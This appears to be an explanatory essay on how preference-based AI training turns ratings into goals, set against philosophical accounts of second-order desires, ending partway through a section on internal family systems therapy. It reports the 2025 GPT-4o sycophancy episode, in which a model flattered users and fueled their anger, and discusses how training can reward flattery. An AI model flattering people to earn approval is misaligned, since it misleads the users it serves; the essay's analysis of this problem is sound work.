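# Second-order desires and inner conflict in preference-based AI training

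## How does training turn a rating into a goal?

Preference-based training adjusts an AI model to produce outputs that people would rate highly. It became standard for chat assistants after 2022, when OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. A rating can be a choice between two answers, a score, or a thumbs up or down. Developers treat each rating as evidence of what the rater prefers, and the usual mathematics allows for only one settled preference. But people's preferences often conflict or change. Someone may enjoy flattery and wish they didn't, or approve an answer and regret it days later.

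Suppose Ana has finished a draft and asks an AI assistant for feedback. It could call the draft excellent, give a mixed answer (the opening is strong, but the middle drags a little), or say candidly that the middle doesn't work and she should cut it. Ana enjoys praise but wishes it moved her less, because she wants the draft to be good and knows she tends to stop revising for the week after a compliment. The assistant praises the draft, and she clicks the thumbs-up.

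The developer receives Ana's question, the answer and a thumbs-up, which doesn't show why she clicked it. Perhaps the praise felt good, or perhaps she thinks, on reflection, that she needed encouragement at this stage. She may have meant only that the answer was quick and polite, in which case she would have given the candid answer the same rating. Ana wants praise, but she also wants to be less moved by it. In terms that philosophers take from Harry Frankfurt, her desire for praise is a first-order desire, a desire for something in the world, and her wish to be less moved by it is a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires. Ana is a divided rater because these desires conflict over the answer.

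### From ratings to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats the recipe OpenAI used for its 2022 model InstructGPT as the standard one. The recipe starts with a base model, which has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?". So developers first train it on examples of good answers, about 10,000 in the standard recipe, until it reliably answers questions.

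Raters compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any output a single score. If several raters have judged the same pair, the developers may first combine their verdicts, such as by majority vote. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score instead of the next word. InstructGPT's reward model learned from answers to 33,000 prompts.

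In the last step, the language model writes answers to a further set of prompts, 31,000 for InstructGPT. The reward model scores them without new human ratings, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ana's click recorded one moment with one draft, but the reward model trained on clicks like hers now scores drafts that no rater has seen, and raising that score is the goal.

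### One score per answer

To get from choices to scores, most developers use a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the praising answer has a score of 2 and the mixed answer a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks the praising answer. Equal scores give 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. If the candid answer has a score of 0, the formula gives an 88% chance that a rater picks the praising answer over it. Raters don't need to compare those two answers directly, because the gap between them is the sum of the other two gaps.

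In practice nobody knows the scores beforehand, so training estimates them from raters' choices. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With scores of 2 for the praising answer and 1 for the mixed one, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the praising answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the mixed one. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty. If raters pick the praising answer in 73 of every 100 comparisons, a gap of about 1 between the two scores gives the lowest average.

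The remaining 27 choices went the other way. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that choices are, in Lambert's words, "a noisy reflection" of it, so it treats the 27 as chance. They may come from careless raters, from raters with different tastes, or from Ana on a day when her wish to improve was stronger, but the formula has no term to separate these cases. For many questions this does little harm. If most raters find one explanation of photosynthesis clearer than another, it is reasonable to treat the exceptions as mistakes.

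Some of the simplification happens before the formula comes in. A standard reward model takes in the prompt and the answer, and nothing about the rater's mood, the hour, or how many answers the rater had already judged that day. Even how strongly a rater feels tends to disappear. In early work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so that a torn rater had to come down on one side; the reward model then learned only which side it was. Lambert mentions a minority of economists who hold that preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, because people have preferences over their own preferences, and adds that this view is "not reflected in the RLHF process". (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for the pipeline above.)

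The reward model only approximates what people want, so if the last step of training maximizes its scores without limit, the language model ends up giving answers that score well but read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, weighted by a setting called β. The best trade-off makes the new probability of an answer proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(score/β), so a smaller β gives the scores more influence.

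If the starting model gives only Ana's three answers, each equally often, then training with β at 1 produces a model that praises 67% of the time, gives the mixed answer 24% of the time and the candid one 9%. The ratio of praising to mixed answers is then 73 to 27, exactly the split among the raters. With β at 0.5, the figures are 87%, 12% and under 2%. Any β below 1 exaggerates the split, and the candid answer vanishes as β approaches zero, even though raters chose a more critical answer over praise more than a quarter of the time.

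Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. The best model's probabilities depend on the scores, so developers can work backward from the probabilities to the scores. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. Developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the chosen answer's probability by a larger factor than the rejected answer's. This takes less computation and is much simpler to run, but it still uses the Bradley-Terry formula and therefore assumes that each answer has a single score.

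### Whom developers ask, and for what

Ratings come from two quite different groups. One is paid annotators, who work from written guidelines that the AI company has agreed with a data vendor. These are often long and full of corner cases. Lambert describes a smaller vendor contract that costs around $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. He says it is still an open question whether annotators follow the guidelines or their own values.

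Ordinary users rate answers without guidelines. Some products ask them which of two answers is better, but more often users can give each answer a thumbs up or thumbs down. A thumb rates only one answer, so it doesn't directly fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Some training methods are designed for such ratings, and developers can also turn them into a separate reward signal. OpenAI did this in an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become markedly sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and fueling their anger.

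OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes, including the use of users' thumbs ratings, that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. Because several things changed at once, the episode can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Before the launch, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The episode does show that users' approval conflicted with the developer's considered judgment.

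Ana has vanity at stake when she compares two replies to her own draft, but an annotator comparing replies to somebody else's draft does not. Given the risk of sycophancy, should the person who writes a prompt also rate the answers? Lambert lists this question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, as unsettled.

How much a rater's own desires matter depends on the rater's role. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. He argues that developers rarely make clear which one they have in mind.

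Under extension, annotators judge as the designers would, in cases the designers have no time to look at. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. An annotator in this role has to work out whether OpenAI would want its assistant to praise a weak draft. If her own fondness for praise affects her answer, that is an error, and the designers can overrule it.

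Annotators who supply evidence tell the designers something they don't already know. If the question is factual, such as whether the middle of the draft deserves the answer's praise, the annotator draws on her knowledge, not her desires. If the question is what a community believes or prefers, she might contribute in either of two ways. She might be a good observer of other people, in which case her own wants are again irrelevant, or she might be one member of a representative sample, in which case her preferences are the data. When the people sampled have conflicting desires, the results are unclear unless we know which of those desires their answers express. Coyne also places Anthropic's early work from 2022 in the evidence category, because the company let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Such a loose instruction leaves plenty of room for ratings to reflect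 what a worker happens to enjoy.

When annotators have authority, their judgments count because of who gives them, much as votes do, and give developers a reason to act even if the developers disagree. Coyne imagines such annotators as a "mini-legislature". He thinks a lone annotator lacks this authority, which requires a random or representative group and designers who have consented to be bound by its judgments. His example is the simple task of asking people which output they prefer. This can be a way to ask them for a decision rather than for evidence.

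This role depends on the rater's own will more than any other, so inner conflict does the most damage here. An annotator with conflicting desires can still report company policy or check a fact, but when told to say what she prefers, she can consult only those desires. Ana is in the same position when she clicks a thumb icon, with even less guidance because the icon comes with no instructions. Coyne warns that even vague instructions produce a "hodgepodge" in which some annotators track the designers' wishes, others track independent standards and others simply decide. Ana is also not part of a representative panel. Any authority she has comes from the draft being hers and the answer being addressed to her. That is a decent reason to let her decide how an assistant talks to her, but a weaker reason to let her click shape how it talks to everyone else.

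### Human ratings in 2026

Developers no longer rely on human ratings alone. In mathematics and programming, they now rely heavily on rewards that a computer assigns by checking whether the answer is right or the program runs. AI models also do much of the rating. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model judges which of two answers fits them better. In a more recent variant, an AI judge evaluates answers using a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI judgment less than a cent.

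Human feedback, though, "continues to play a central role" in this stage of training, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), alongside data that developers generate from written constitutions and specifications. The paper also reports that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on human feedback, with little transparency about the process. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and states that chats may be used in training if a user has given feedback on them, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The exact mix of human and AI ratings in the leading models is not public. Lambert reports that the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage, and expects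 that AI feedback will never fully replace it.

How much these other signals can take over depends on the question. A computer can check Ana's arithmetic, but there is no such test for how warm or blunt an assistant should be about her draft. A constitution can settle that by telling the model to be candid. But as Coyne points out, designers who choose the principles are again extending their own judgment, so they, rather than Ana, would decide between her two desires. Lambert takes preference training to be largely about tone and style, which is also where Ana's desires conflict.

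## Do second-order desires speak for the person?

On one view, Ana's wish to be less moved by praise speaks for her, while her enjoyment of it only happens to her. If so, a developer who wants to serve Ana should care more about the wish than about the click. This view owes much of its influence to Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), a paper on what distinguishes persons from other creatures with minds.

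Frankfurt argues that persons care which desires move them. Animals want things, and some appear to deliberate, but only humans seem to evaluate their own motives. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that moves someone "all the way to action". People have many desires they never act on, and they can intend one thing and do another. If Ana intends to revise tonight but watches television instead, her will in this sense is to watch television.

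Wanting to have a desire doesn't always mean wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving felt like. The physician wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly make sure that he can't. He has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition. A second-order volition is a desire to be moved to act by a particular first-order desire. Ana has one, because when she asks for feedback, she wants to act on her desire for a good draft. Frankfurt thinks that second-order volitions, rather than second-order desires in general, are essential to being a person.

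### Three addicts and three clicks

Frankfurt illustrates the theory with three addicts. They have the same physical addiction, and each gives in whenever the craving comes.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition to act on the desire to refrain. Frankfurt says that by forming this volition, the addict makes that desire "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other. He can therefore meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug isn't his.

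The willing addict is delighted to be addicted. If the craving faded, he would try to revive it. His will isn't free, since he would act on the craving whether or not he approved of it. But Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, because he also wants the craving to move him.

The third addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, someone with no second-order volitions. He may have the same conflicting desires as the unwilling addict, and he may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt counts very young children and all nonhuman animals with desires as wantons, and thinks adults sometimes act wantonly. He admits that refusing to call wantons persons is "somewhat arbitrary". MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II*, a set of lecture notes, also describes this refusal as a bit stipulative.

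The example also works with praise in place of the drug. Ana wants praise but wishes she didn't. Ben wants it and is glad he does, because he writes more when somebody cheers him on. Carla likes compliments and has never thought about whether she wants to like them. All three get an answer that praises them and click the thumbs-up.

The clicks can show which desire the raters acted on, but only if the raters were responding to the praise. They don't show whether the raters wanted to act on that desire. The reward model would learn the same scores whether all 73 choices of praise in the earlier example came from people like Ben or all came from people like Ana.

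Ana and Ben might well behave differently elsewhere. Ana might tell the assistant to be blunt, or give the draft to a stern friend, while Ben would do neither. Frankfurt's distinction therefore has observable consequences, but a thumbs-up doesn't show it.

The comparison with addiction also makes Ana's case look a little stronger than it is. Frankfurt's addicts have irresistible cravings, but Ana could easily have clicked the thumbs-down. That weakens her claim that she was moved by a foreign force, and it is fair to wonder how much she minds.

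### Is the higher desire more her own?

Watson (1975) argues in *Free Agency* that a desire doesn't gain authority by being about another desire. Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Ana wants praise, and she also wants not to be moved by that desire. Someone could have both desires and not care which prevailed, in which case she would be a wanton about her second-order desires.

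If Ana's wish to be tougher about praise is hers because she approves of it, then her approval is a third-order desire, and it needs backing too. She might suspect that the wish is only joyless perfectionism and want to be rid of it, and then distrust that suspicion as laziness. Frankfurt recognized this problem, writing that nothing in theory limits the series and that in practice only common sense and "a saving fatigue" prevent people from continuing it forever.

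Frankfurt's first reply was that a person can stop at some order of desire without stopping arbitrarily. Suppose someone wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. If we ask whether he wants to want to want this, he can properly say that the question doesn't arise, because his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson found this either lame or an admission that commitment, and not the order of the desire, makes a desire the person's own. Watson has a point, because someone who decides to ask no more questions still hasn't answered them.

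Watson himself proposes looking at what people value. Following Plato, he holds that judgments about what is good can move us, and that appetites and passions can move us independently of those judgments. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to smash his opponent's face with the racquet. Neither sees anything good in the act. More often, people see some good in what they desire but want it more than they think it is worth. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends she would set out "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as making for a good and defensible life.

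On this picture, people's practical thinking usually starts with the world and not with themselves. Ana asks what would improve the draft and concludes that she needs feedback on the middle. She then wishes to be less moved by praise because it gets in the way of that feedback. This seems to me the more natural description of most divided raters, and it makes Ana's opinion about which feedback is worth having more important to a developer than her attitude toward her own vanity. Her opinion about feedback is also easier to ask about.

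The timing of the question matters, though. Watson notes that some desires color a person's evaluations for as long as the desires last. Just after a compliment, Ana may sincerely judge that the draft deserved it, then change her mind the next morning. Economists explain some such reversals by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. If the developer asks about her values while she is still enjoying the compliment, her answer may only measure that enjoyment a second time.

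Watson later conceded, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), that his view didn't account for cases where people wholeheartedly embrace something because it is fun or thrilling, even though they don't judge it best. If Ana enjoyed a compliment in that spirit, it would be odd to call her enjoyment alien to her merely because she rated candor higher.

### Wholeheartedness, satisfaction and policies

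Frankfurt returned to the regress in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), where he compared commitment to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures can check the result, then check that check. Her decision to stop need not be arbitrary or due to tiredness, because she may be confident that further checks would agree. Similarly, someone who commits decisively believes that more reflection wouldn't change her mind. A person is wholehearted when she has no unresolved conflict about where she stands, even if she still feels the unwanted desire.

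This version treats identification as something a person does. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) quotes Frankfurt's remark that a person, "in making a decision by which he identifies with a desire, constitutes himself". If that is right, there may be no fact about which desire is really Ana's until she makes up her mind. A perfect measurement of her psychology when she clicked would show two desires but no decision between them.

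In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt relied less on decisions. He said that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning she has no active interest in changing her condition. This satisfaction is an absence of restlessness rather than a further attitude she would have to endorse, so the regress never starts. Michael Bratman objected that people can lack that restlessness because they are exhausted or depressed. For example, a writer who has given up on getting better may be undisturbed by her love of praise without identifying with it.

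*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) credits Bratman with developing ideas from both Frankfurt and Watson. He argues that plans and policies have authority because of their role in a person's life. People make promises and start books that take years, relying on their future selves to follow through, and their plans and policies tie these efforts together over time. Some policies are about desires. Ana might adopt a policy of not treating the pleasantness of a comment as a reason for anything while she is revising. Bratman would say that this policy speaks for her because it helps to make her one agent over time, provided that it doesn't conflict with her other policies of this kind.

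For training, this suggests that a standing instruction to the assistant is better evidence of what Ana stands for than a click. She wrote it to govern many occasions, and she has had the chance to withdraw it. But many people have no policy about flattery. Others have conflicting policies, and Bratman's account doesn't determine what they stand for. Frankfurt's account has a similar limit, since he allowed that someone whose second-order desires conflict may end up with no second-order volition.

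### Where higher desires come from

Suppose Ana wants to be unmoved by praise because her teachers told her for years that enjoying compliments is vain. Her wish is higher-order and may be steady, but it isn't clear that it is any more her own than the pleasure she takes in a kind word.

Watson raises this worry about people who were brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong. The aversion can survive in someone who no longer sees any reason to stay married. She expresses it as a value ("divorce is wicked") and feels guilty when she goes against it, but it doesn't reflect her current judgment. Watson concludes that people can be as estranged from their conscience as from their appetites. This distinction helps if Ana has already rejected her teachers' view, but it helps less if she has absorbed that view so well that she would defend it when thinking calmly, since Watson would then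 have to count it among her values.

Frankfurt puts no restriction on how people come to have their second-order volitions. He says a person may be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming them, and he sees no incoherence in someone else being responsible for her having the will she wants. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *Stanovich on CEV*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich compares self-criticism to repairing a boat at sea. The crew has to stand on some planks while mending others, and may be standing on a rotten one. Stanovich points out that nothing in Frankfurt's theory guarantees that a person's higher-order judgments aren't themselves harming her.

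Suppose a chat assistant flatters Ana daily and tells her that great writers always trusted their admirers. After a year she is glad to be moved by praise. She has become a willing lover of praise, like Ben. Frankfurt looks at how her desires fit together now, not at how she came to have them, so he would have to say that she acts on the will she wants. I think the most serious reason not to treat endorsement as decisive in training is that the system it is supposed to guide could have produced it. But a developer who sets Ana's endorsement aside could be accused of paternalism.

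### When the lower desire is right

Most philosophers now think people can intentionally act against their own better judgment, which is called akrasia, or weakness of will. Socrates, however, held that nobody who believes a better course is open to him will continue with a worse one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*. If he was right, Ana's click would at least show what she judged best when she clicked.

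*The varying rationality of weakness of the will* (Messerli, Fink and Reuter, 2022) offers some evidence. Online participants imagined being on a diet when a colleague brings in their favorite pastries, or lying on the couch with a job application to write when a favorite film comes on. They rated how valuable each option was, all things considered, and then said what they would do. Of the 505 people in the analysis, 121 chose the tempting option, and 54 of those had rated the diet or the application higher. Of the 384 who chose the diet or the application, only 19 had rated the tempting option higher.

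The choices were hypothetical, and some participants may have taken "valuable" to mean useful for their long-term goals. But in these scenarios, virtuous choices were a good guide to what people said they valued, while tempting choices were barely better than chance. If the same is true of ratings of AI answers, we could learn more about a rater's values from a thumbs-up for candor than from one for flattery.

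The participants also judged how rational their own choices were. They judged a choice somewhat less rational when it went against their stated values, but far less rational when it was the pastry or the film, even if that was the option they valued. People who feel that they chose badly may therefore be reporting what they think they ought to do, which brings back the worry about Ana's teachers.

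Philosophers long agreed that akrasia, acting against one's own judgment, is irrational, which suggests that the judgment is the part worth listening to. Tenenbaum notes that this agreement has recently weakened, and Nomy Arpaly has done much to weaken it. Her best-known case is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is stealing from Jim's owner. Huck sets off to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting runaways, he can't do it. He lies to protect Jim and then reproaches himself for being too weak to do right.

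In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit for this. Over months of companionship he has come to see Jim as a fellow human being, and he acts on that perception, although he never turns it into a principle. If Huck's considered judgment, which comes from a slaveholding society, speaks for him, then the best thing he does counts as a lapse.

Arpaly's other, more everyday example is Emily, who has always believed that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. In graduate school she becomes restless and sad, for reasons that do count against her being there, and she quits on impulse and calls herself irrational. In *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000), Arpaly argues that leaving is more rational than staying, because Emily's feelings respond to reasons that her judgment has missed. *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) reaches a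 related conclusion, that akratic actions are often irrational or blameworthy but needn't be. Yao goes further in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, arguing that a person can even show strength of will in acting against her best judgment.

Perhaps Ana is like Emily. She may have noticed, without putting it into words, that harsh comments make her abandon drafts, and her click may be a response to that. Or she may just be vain. Arpaly's cases undermine the rule that the higher-order desire wins by default, but they don't give first-order desires any general authority. Huck's sympathy is worth following because it responds to something that matters, whereas a sudden urge to hit someone with a racquet doesn't. Which of Ana's desires deserves weight depends on what each responds to, which can't be determined from its order or strength.

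Some philosophers deny that inner conflict has to be resolved in favor of one side. Frankfurt treats severe division as a kind of breakdown, in which a person becomes "a helpless bystander to the forces that move him". David Velleman, in *Identification and Identity* (2002), replies with the case of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. Velleman argues that the patient became ill because he disowned his hatred, and that he would have done better to accept both feelings as his own. D. Justin Coates, in *A Wholehearted Defense of Ambivalence* (2017), argues that ambivalence can be a reasonable response to the reasons a person has.

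A writer can reasonably want both encouragement and criticism from an assistant, because encouragement keeps people writing and criticism improves what they write. If she picks praise on Monday and criticism on Thursday, both choices may be sensible, but the Bradley-Terry model would treat the variation as chance.

### Preferences among preferences

Economists and decision theorists have tried to make room for such conflicts in the language of choice. Richard Jeffrey did so in *Preferences among Preferences* (1974). In his decision theory, the things that people rank are propositions, and "Ana prefers praise to candor" is itself a proposition. Ana can therefore rank it against its opposite. Writing > for "is preferred to", her position is:

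praise > candor

(candor > praise) > (praise > candor)

The two lines are consistent, because she ranks answers in the first and preferences between answers in the second. A reward model can represent the first by giving the praising answer a higher score, but it can't represent the second, because it scores only answers.

Whether a rational person could be in this position depends on what "prefers" means. If Ana's preference for praise already takes into account everything she cares about, including the quality of the draft and her hopes for her own character, she seems to have no reason left to wish it were different. The notation describes her well only if the first line means something narrower, such as what she enjoys or tends to pick.

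The second line doesn't automatically override the first either. Ana's wish to care less about praise is a good reason to do things that would change her, such as practicing with tougher readers. It is a reason to want the candid answer today only if getting it would help her care less about praise. Her ordinary first-order desire for a good draft is a much more direct reason to want that answer.

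In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objects that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent her welfare, her idea of what should be done, and her actual choices. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asks, in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes. He adds that a person would be "a bit of a fool" if she had no use for the distinctions between them.

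Sen's remedy is to treat people as having several preference rankings, along with a meta-ranking that orders those rankings. He applies it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If both acted as though they had more cooperative preferences, both would do better even by their actual preferences. A person can therefore have good reason to rank another set of preferences above her own without supposing that the other set is her true self. This seems a healthier way to think about Ana than searching for her real desire. Her rankings by enjoyment and by usefulness are both hers, and she may want an assistant to follow the usefulness ranking when she is revising and the enjoyment ranking when she has had a terrible week.

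Could anyone recover such higher rankings from choices? Silva-Leander (2024), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, looks for versions of the economists' axiom of revealed preference that are compatible with Sen's critique and so don't assume that people consistently maximize one utility. Ji (2026), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, begins with a wife who is upset about the undone dishes. When her spouse asks why she didn't just say so, she replies, "Because you should want to do it."

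The wife cares about having clean dishes and about what doing them unprompted would reveal. Ji therefore models someone who values another person's choice both for its outcome and for showing that the chooser preferred that outcome to everything else available. His axioms make it possible to distinguish the two kinds of value.

The method would have Ana compare two situations. In the first, the assistant offers only a candid answer. In the second, it also offers praise, and she picks the candid answer. The feedback is the same in both, so if she would rather be in the second, that reflects a preference about her own preferences. But she has to evaluate whole situations, including the options she turned down, while in an ordinary comparison she only picks an answer. An earlier draft, *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, also defines preferring a preference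 as preferring to behave as if one held it. This is weaker than Frankfurt's idea. If Ana picked candor only to look tough, she would be behaving as if she preferred it without being moved by a desire for candor.

### What recommender systems learn from behavior

Brown applies Frankfurt's theory to the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media. He writes about authenticity, one dimension of which is acting on the desires one reflectively endorses. He calls this volitional alignment and argues that current recommenders work against it by design.

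These systems rank posts largely by predicted behavior. In a simplified formula that Brown reproduces, a post's score is the probability that the user will like it, plus 3 times the probability of a comment, 10 times the probability of a share, and 4 times the expected viewing time. The post loses points if it is likely to be clickbait, low-quality news or the work of a fake account. The formula accounts for quality, but not for whether the user is glad to be someone who watches such posts.

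Brown imagines skipping one video and stopping at another for twelve seconds. He might enjoy such videos and want more of them, or the video might have caught his eye even though he thinks watching it is a waste of time. He might also be hate-watching it, or have stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him. The system can't distinguish these cases, and in all of them it is likely to show him more of the same. So someone who gives in to clickbait but wishes it didn't tempt her gets more of it.

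Brown, following Sen, argues that "mere observation of actual choices" can't reveal what people prefer, and that we also need introspection and discussion. This is too strong as a general claim about behavior. Brown cites an experiment in which most participants set binding limits on their own screen time, behavior that reveals a second-order desire rather well. His argument works best against signals like viewing time, which record what held someone's attention and involve no considered decision.

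A thumbs-up is better than that, because Ana clicked it on purpose and knew she was giving an opinion. But it only gives her opinion of the answer, and Brown thinks a recommender should ask users what they would like to be shown in the future. He favors surveys, a choice of ranking algorithms and recommenders that users can talk to, though he acknowledges that many users don't bother with the controls they already have.

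Asking someone about a second-order desire may help create that desire. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. Her frustration might surface only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer, and she might come to endorse her desire to be a painter only by thinking about the question. Before the conversation, she had no settled second-order desire to detect. The same may be true of Carla, who has never thought about whether she likes being flattered. If a developer asks her, she may form the desire while answering, and the wording of the question may influence which desire she forms.

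## Is a person made of parts, and which part rates?

In Frankfurt's theory, each person has one point of view from which she takes sides among her desires. Richard Schwartz, who began developing a form of psychotherapy called internal family systems (IFS) in the early 1980s, holds that everyone's mind contains several parts, each with its own point of view, aims and fears. If he is right, asking what Ana wants may be like asking what a family wants, and her rating may reflect whichever part was in charge when she clicked.

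Schwartz began as a family therapist who hoped to cure young people of bulimia by changing how their families behaved. It didn't work, so he asked his patients why. He told McAllen (2025), in *The Rapid and Dubious Rise of the Internet's New Favorite Therapy*, that they described an inner critic that attacked them when something went wrong. The attack would reach a part that felt worthless and lonely, and they would then binge to escape that feeling.

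The vocabulary of IFS fits this sequence closely. In the Center for Self Leadership's *Basic Assumptions of the IFS Model*, exiles are young, hurt parts that become isolated from the rest of the mind. Managers run daily life and try to prevent any hurt or rejection that would reach the exiles, by striving, controlling, evaluating or looking after other people. Firefighters have the same goal but use different methods. When an exile's pain breaks through anyway, they try to stop it quickly with drink, food or self-harm.

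Everyone also has a Self, which is not a part. In *Introduction to the Internal Family Systems Model*, Schwartz (2001) describes it as calm, curious and compassionate, and says that even people with terrible childhoods have one. The Self should lead and the parts should advise. A part that has lost trust in the Self may take over, which IFS therapists call blending. Schwartz writes that a person fighting with her partner can suddenly become her own defensive part. She sees the partner through its eyes, says nasty things, and later wonders who that was. In unblending, the part steps back so she can notice the defensiveness instead of speaking from it.

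### Who clicked?

Schwartz traces his own dread of public speaking to a humiliation at school. Suppose Ana has a similar memory, of a teacher reading her essay to the class as an example of bad writing. In IFS terms, the ashamed schoolgirl is an exile.

One of Ana's managers might assume that nobody can shame her for faults she has already found. Schwartz's client Ted had a critic like this. When he listened to it, he learned that it was pushing him to be perfect so that no one would criticize him, and making him feel terrible so that other people's judgments wouldn't catch him unprepared. If Ana rates while blended with such a manager, she marks the praise down and the candid answer up. She looks like an ideal rater, severe and eager to improve. But she might do the same with an excellent draft, because the manager is guarding against humiliation, not assessing the middle section. Another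 client, David, constantly heard how great he was but couldn't take it in. A reward model trained on ratings from people like David could learn to give warm, accurate praise a low score.

A firefighter would rate differently. Suppose the assistant gives the candid answer first and Ana's old shame comes back. She asks again, gets praise this time, and clicks the thumbs-up in relief. Her approval is sincere, but she is approving the end of a bad feeling, and almost any kind words would have led to the same rating.

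If Ana is unblended, she notices both the sting and the urge to be strict, and can ask which answer would help. She may well choose the candid one. She may also decide that after a terrible week she needs encouragement to keep writing, and click the thumbs-up for praise just as the firefighter did. So we can't tell where a click came from by which answer it favors or how mature it seems. The difference would appear in her other ratings, because the firefighter's approval depends on Ana having just been hurt, the manager's severity hardly depends on the draft, and the unblended judgment should change when the draft does.

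### When the stern voice is a part too

In *The Larger Self* (Psychotherapy Networker, 2004), Schwartz describes his best-known case, which reads almost like a reply to Frankfurt. His client Diane heard a pessimistic voice telling her she was hopeless. He had her ask the voice why, and it said it wanted to stop her from taking risks and getting hurt. Schwartz thought Diane could now negotiate with it, but she was furious and told it to leave her alone.

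On Frankfurt's account, Diane's anger looks like a second-order attitude that represents her own view, as the unwilling addict's represents his. But Schwartz remembered that Diane had described a long war between the pessimist and a voice that pushed her to achieve, and he suspected that he was now talking to that voice. He asked her to have it step back. When it did, her anger went away, and she said calmly that she was grateful to the pessimist for trying to protect her and sorry that it had to work so hard.

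If Schwartz read the case correctly, a second-order desire can simply be one part's hostility to another. Ana's wish to be less moved by praise might be the manager attacking the part of her that still hopes for it. Watson had already objected that second-order desires are just more contenders in the conflict. Schwartz adds that some managers do their job by criticizing other parts, which would explain why a contender might sound like a judge.

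Schwartz and Frankfurt also differ on the remedy. Frankfurt's addict withdraws from the unwanted desire, but Schwartz thinks that doing so makes things worse. He reports that when he and his clients tried to get rid of destructive impulses, the impulses often grew stronger or returned in another form. He aims to hear each part out until it can take on a less extreme role. An IFS therapist would therefore ask what the part behind each of Ana's two desires is afraid of, rather than which desire to serve. She might find that Ana wants candor about the draft without contempt for its author, which none of the three answers quite offers.

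But IFS has its own hierarchy, with the Self at the top, so it needs a way to recognize the Self. The therapist usually asks how the client feels toward the part in question, and attributes anger or fear to another part and curiosity or compassion to the Self. This test can fail even on IFS's own terms, since the Center for Self Leadership lists mistaking a part for the Self among therapists' common errors. The test also guarantees that the Self will seem compassionate, whatever people are like, because it attributes every hostile attitude toward a part to another part. Calm doesn't guarantee good judgment either, since Ana could feel serene about the draft and still be wrong about the middle.

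### Does the therapy help?

The evidence for internal family systems (IFS) therapy is thin given how popular it is. *A randomized controlled trial of an internal family systems-based psychotherapeutic intervention* (Shadick, Sowell and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The researchers randomly assigned 39 patients to an IFS group for nine months and 40 to receive educational material by mail. At the end, the IFS patients scored about 15 points better than the others on scales of both overall pain and physical function. A year later, they still reported less joint pain, fewer depressive symptoms and more self-compassion. Anxiety, confidence in their own abilities and disease activity showed no lasting improvement.

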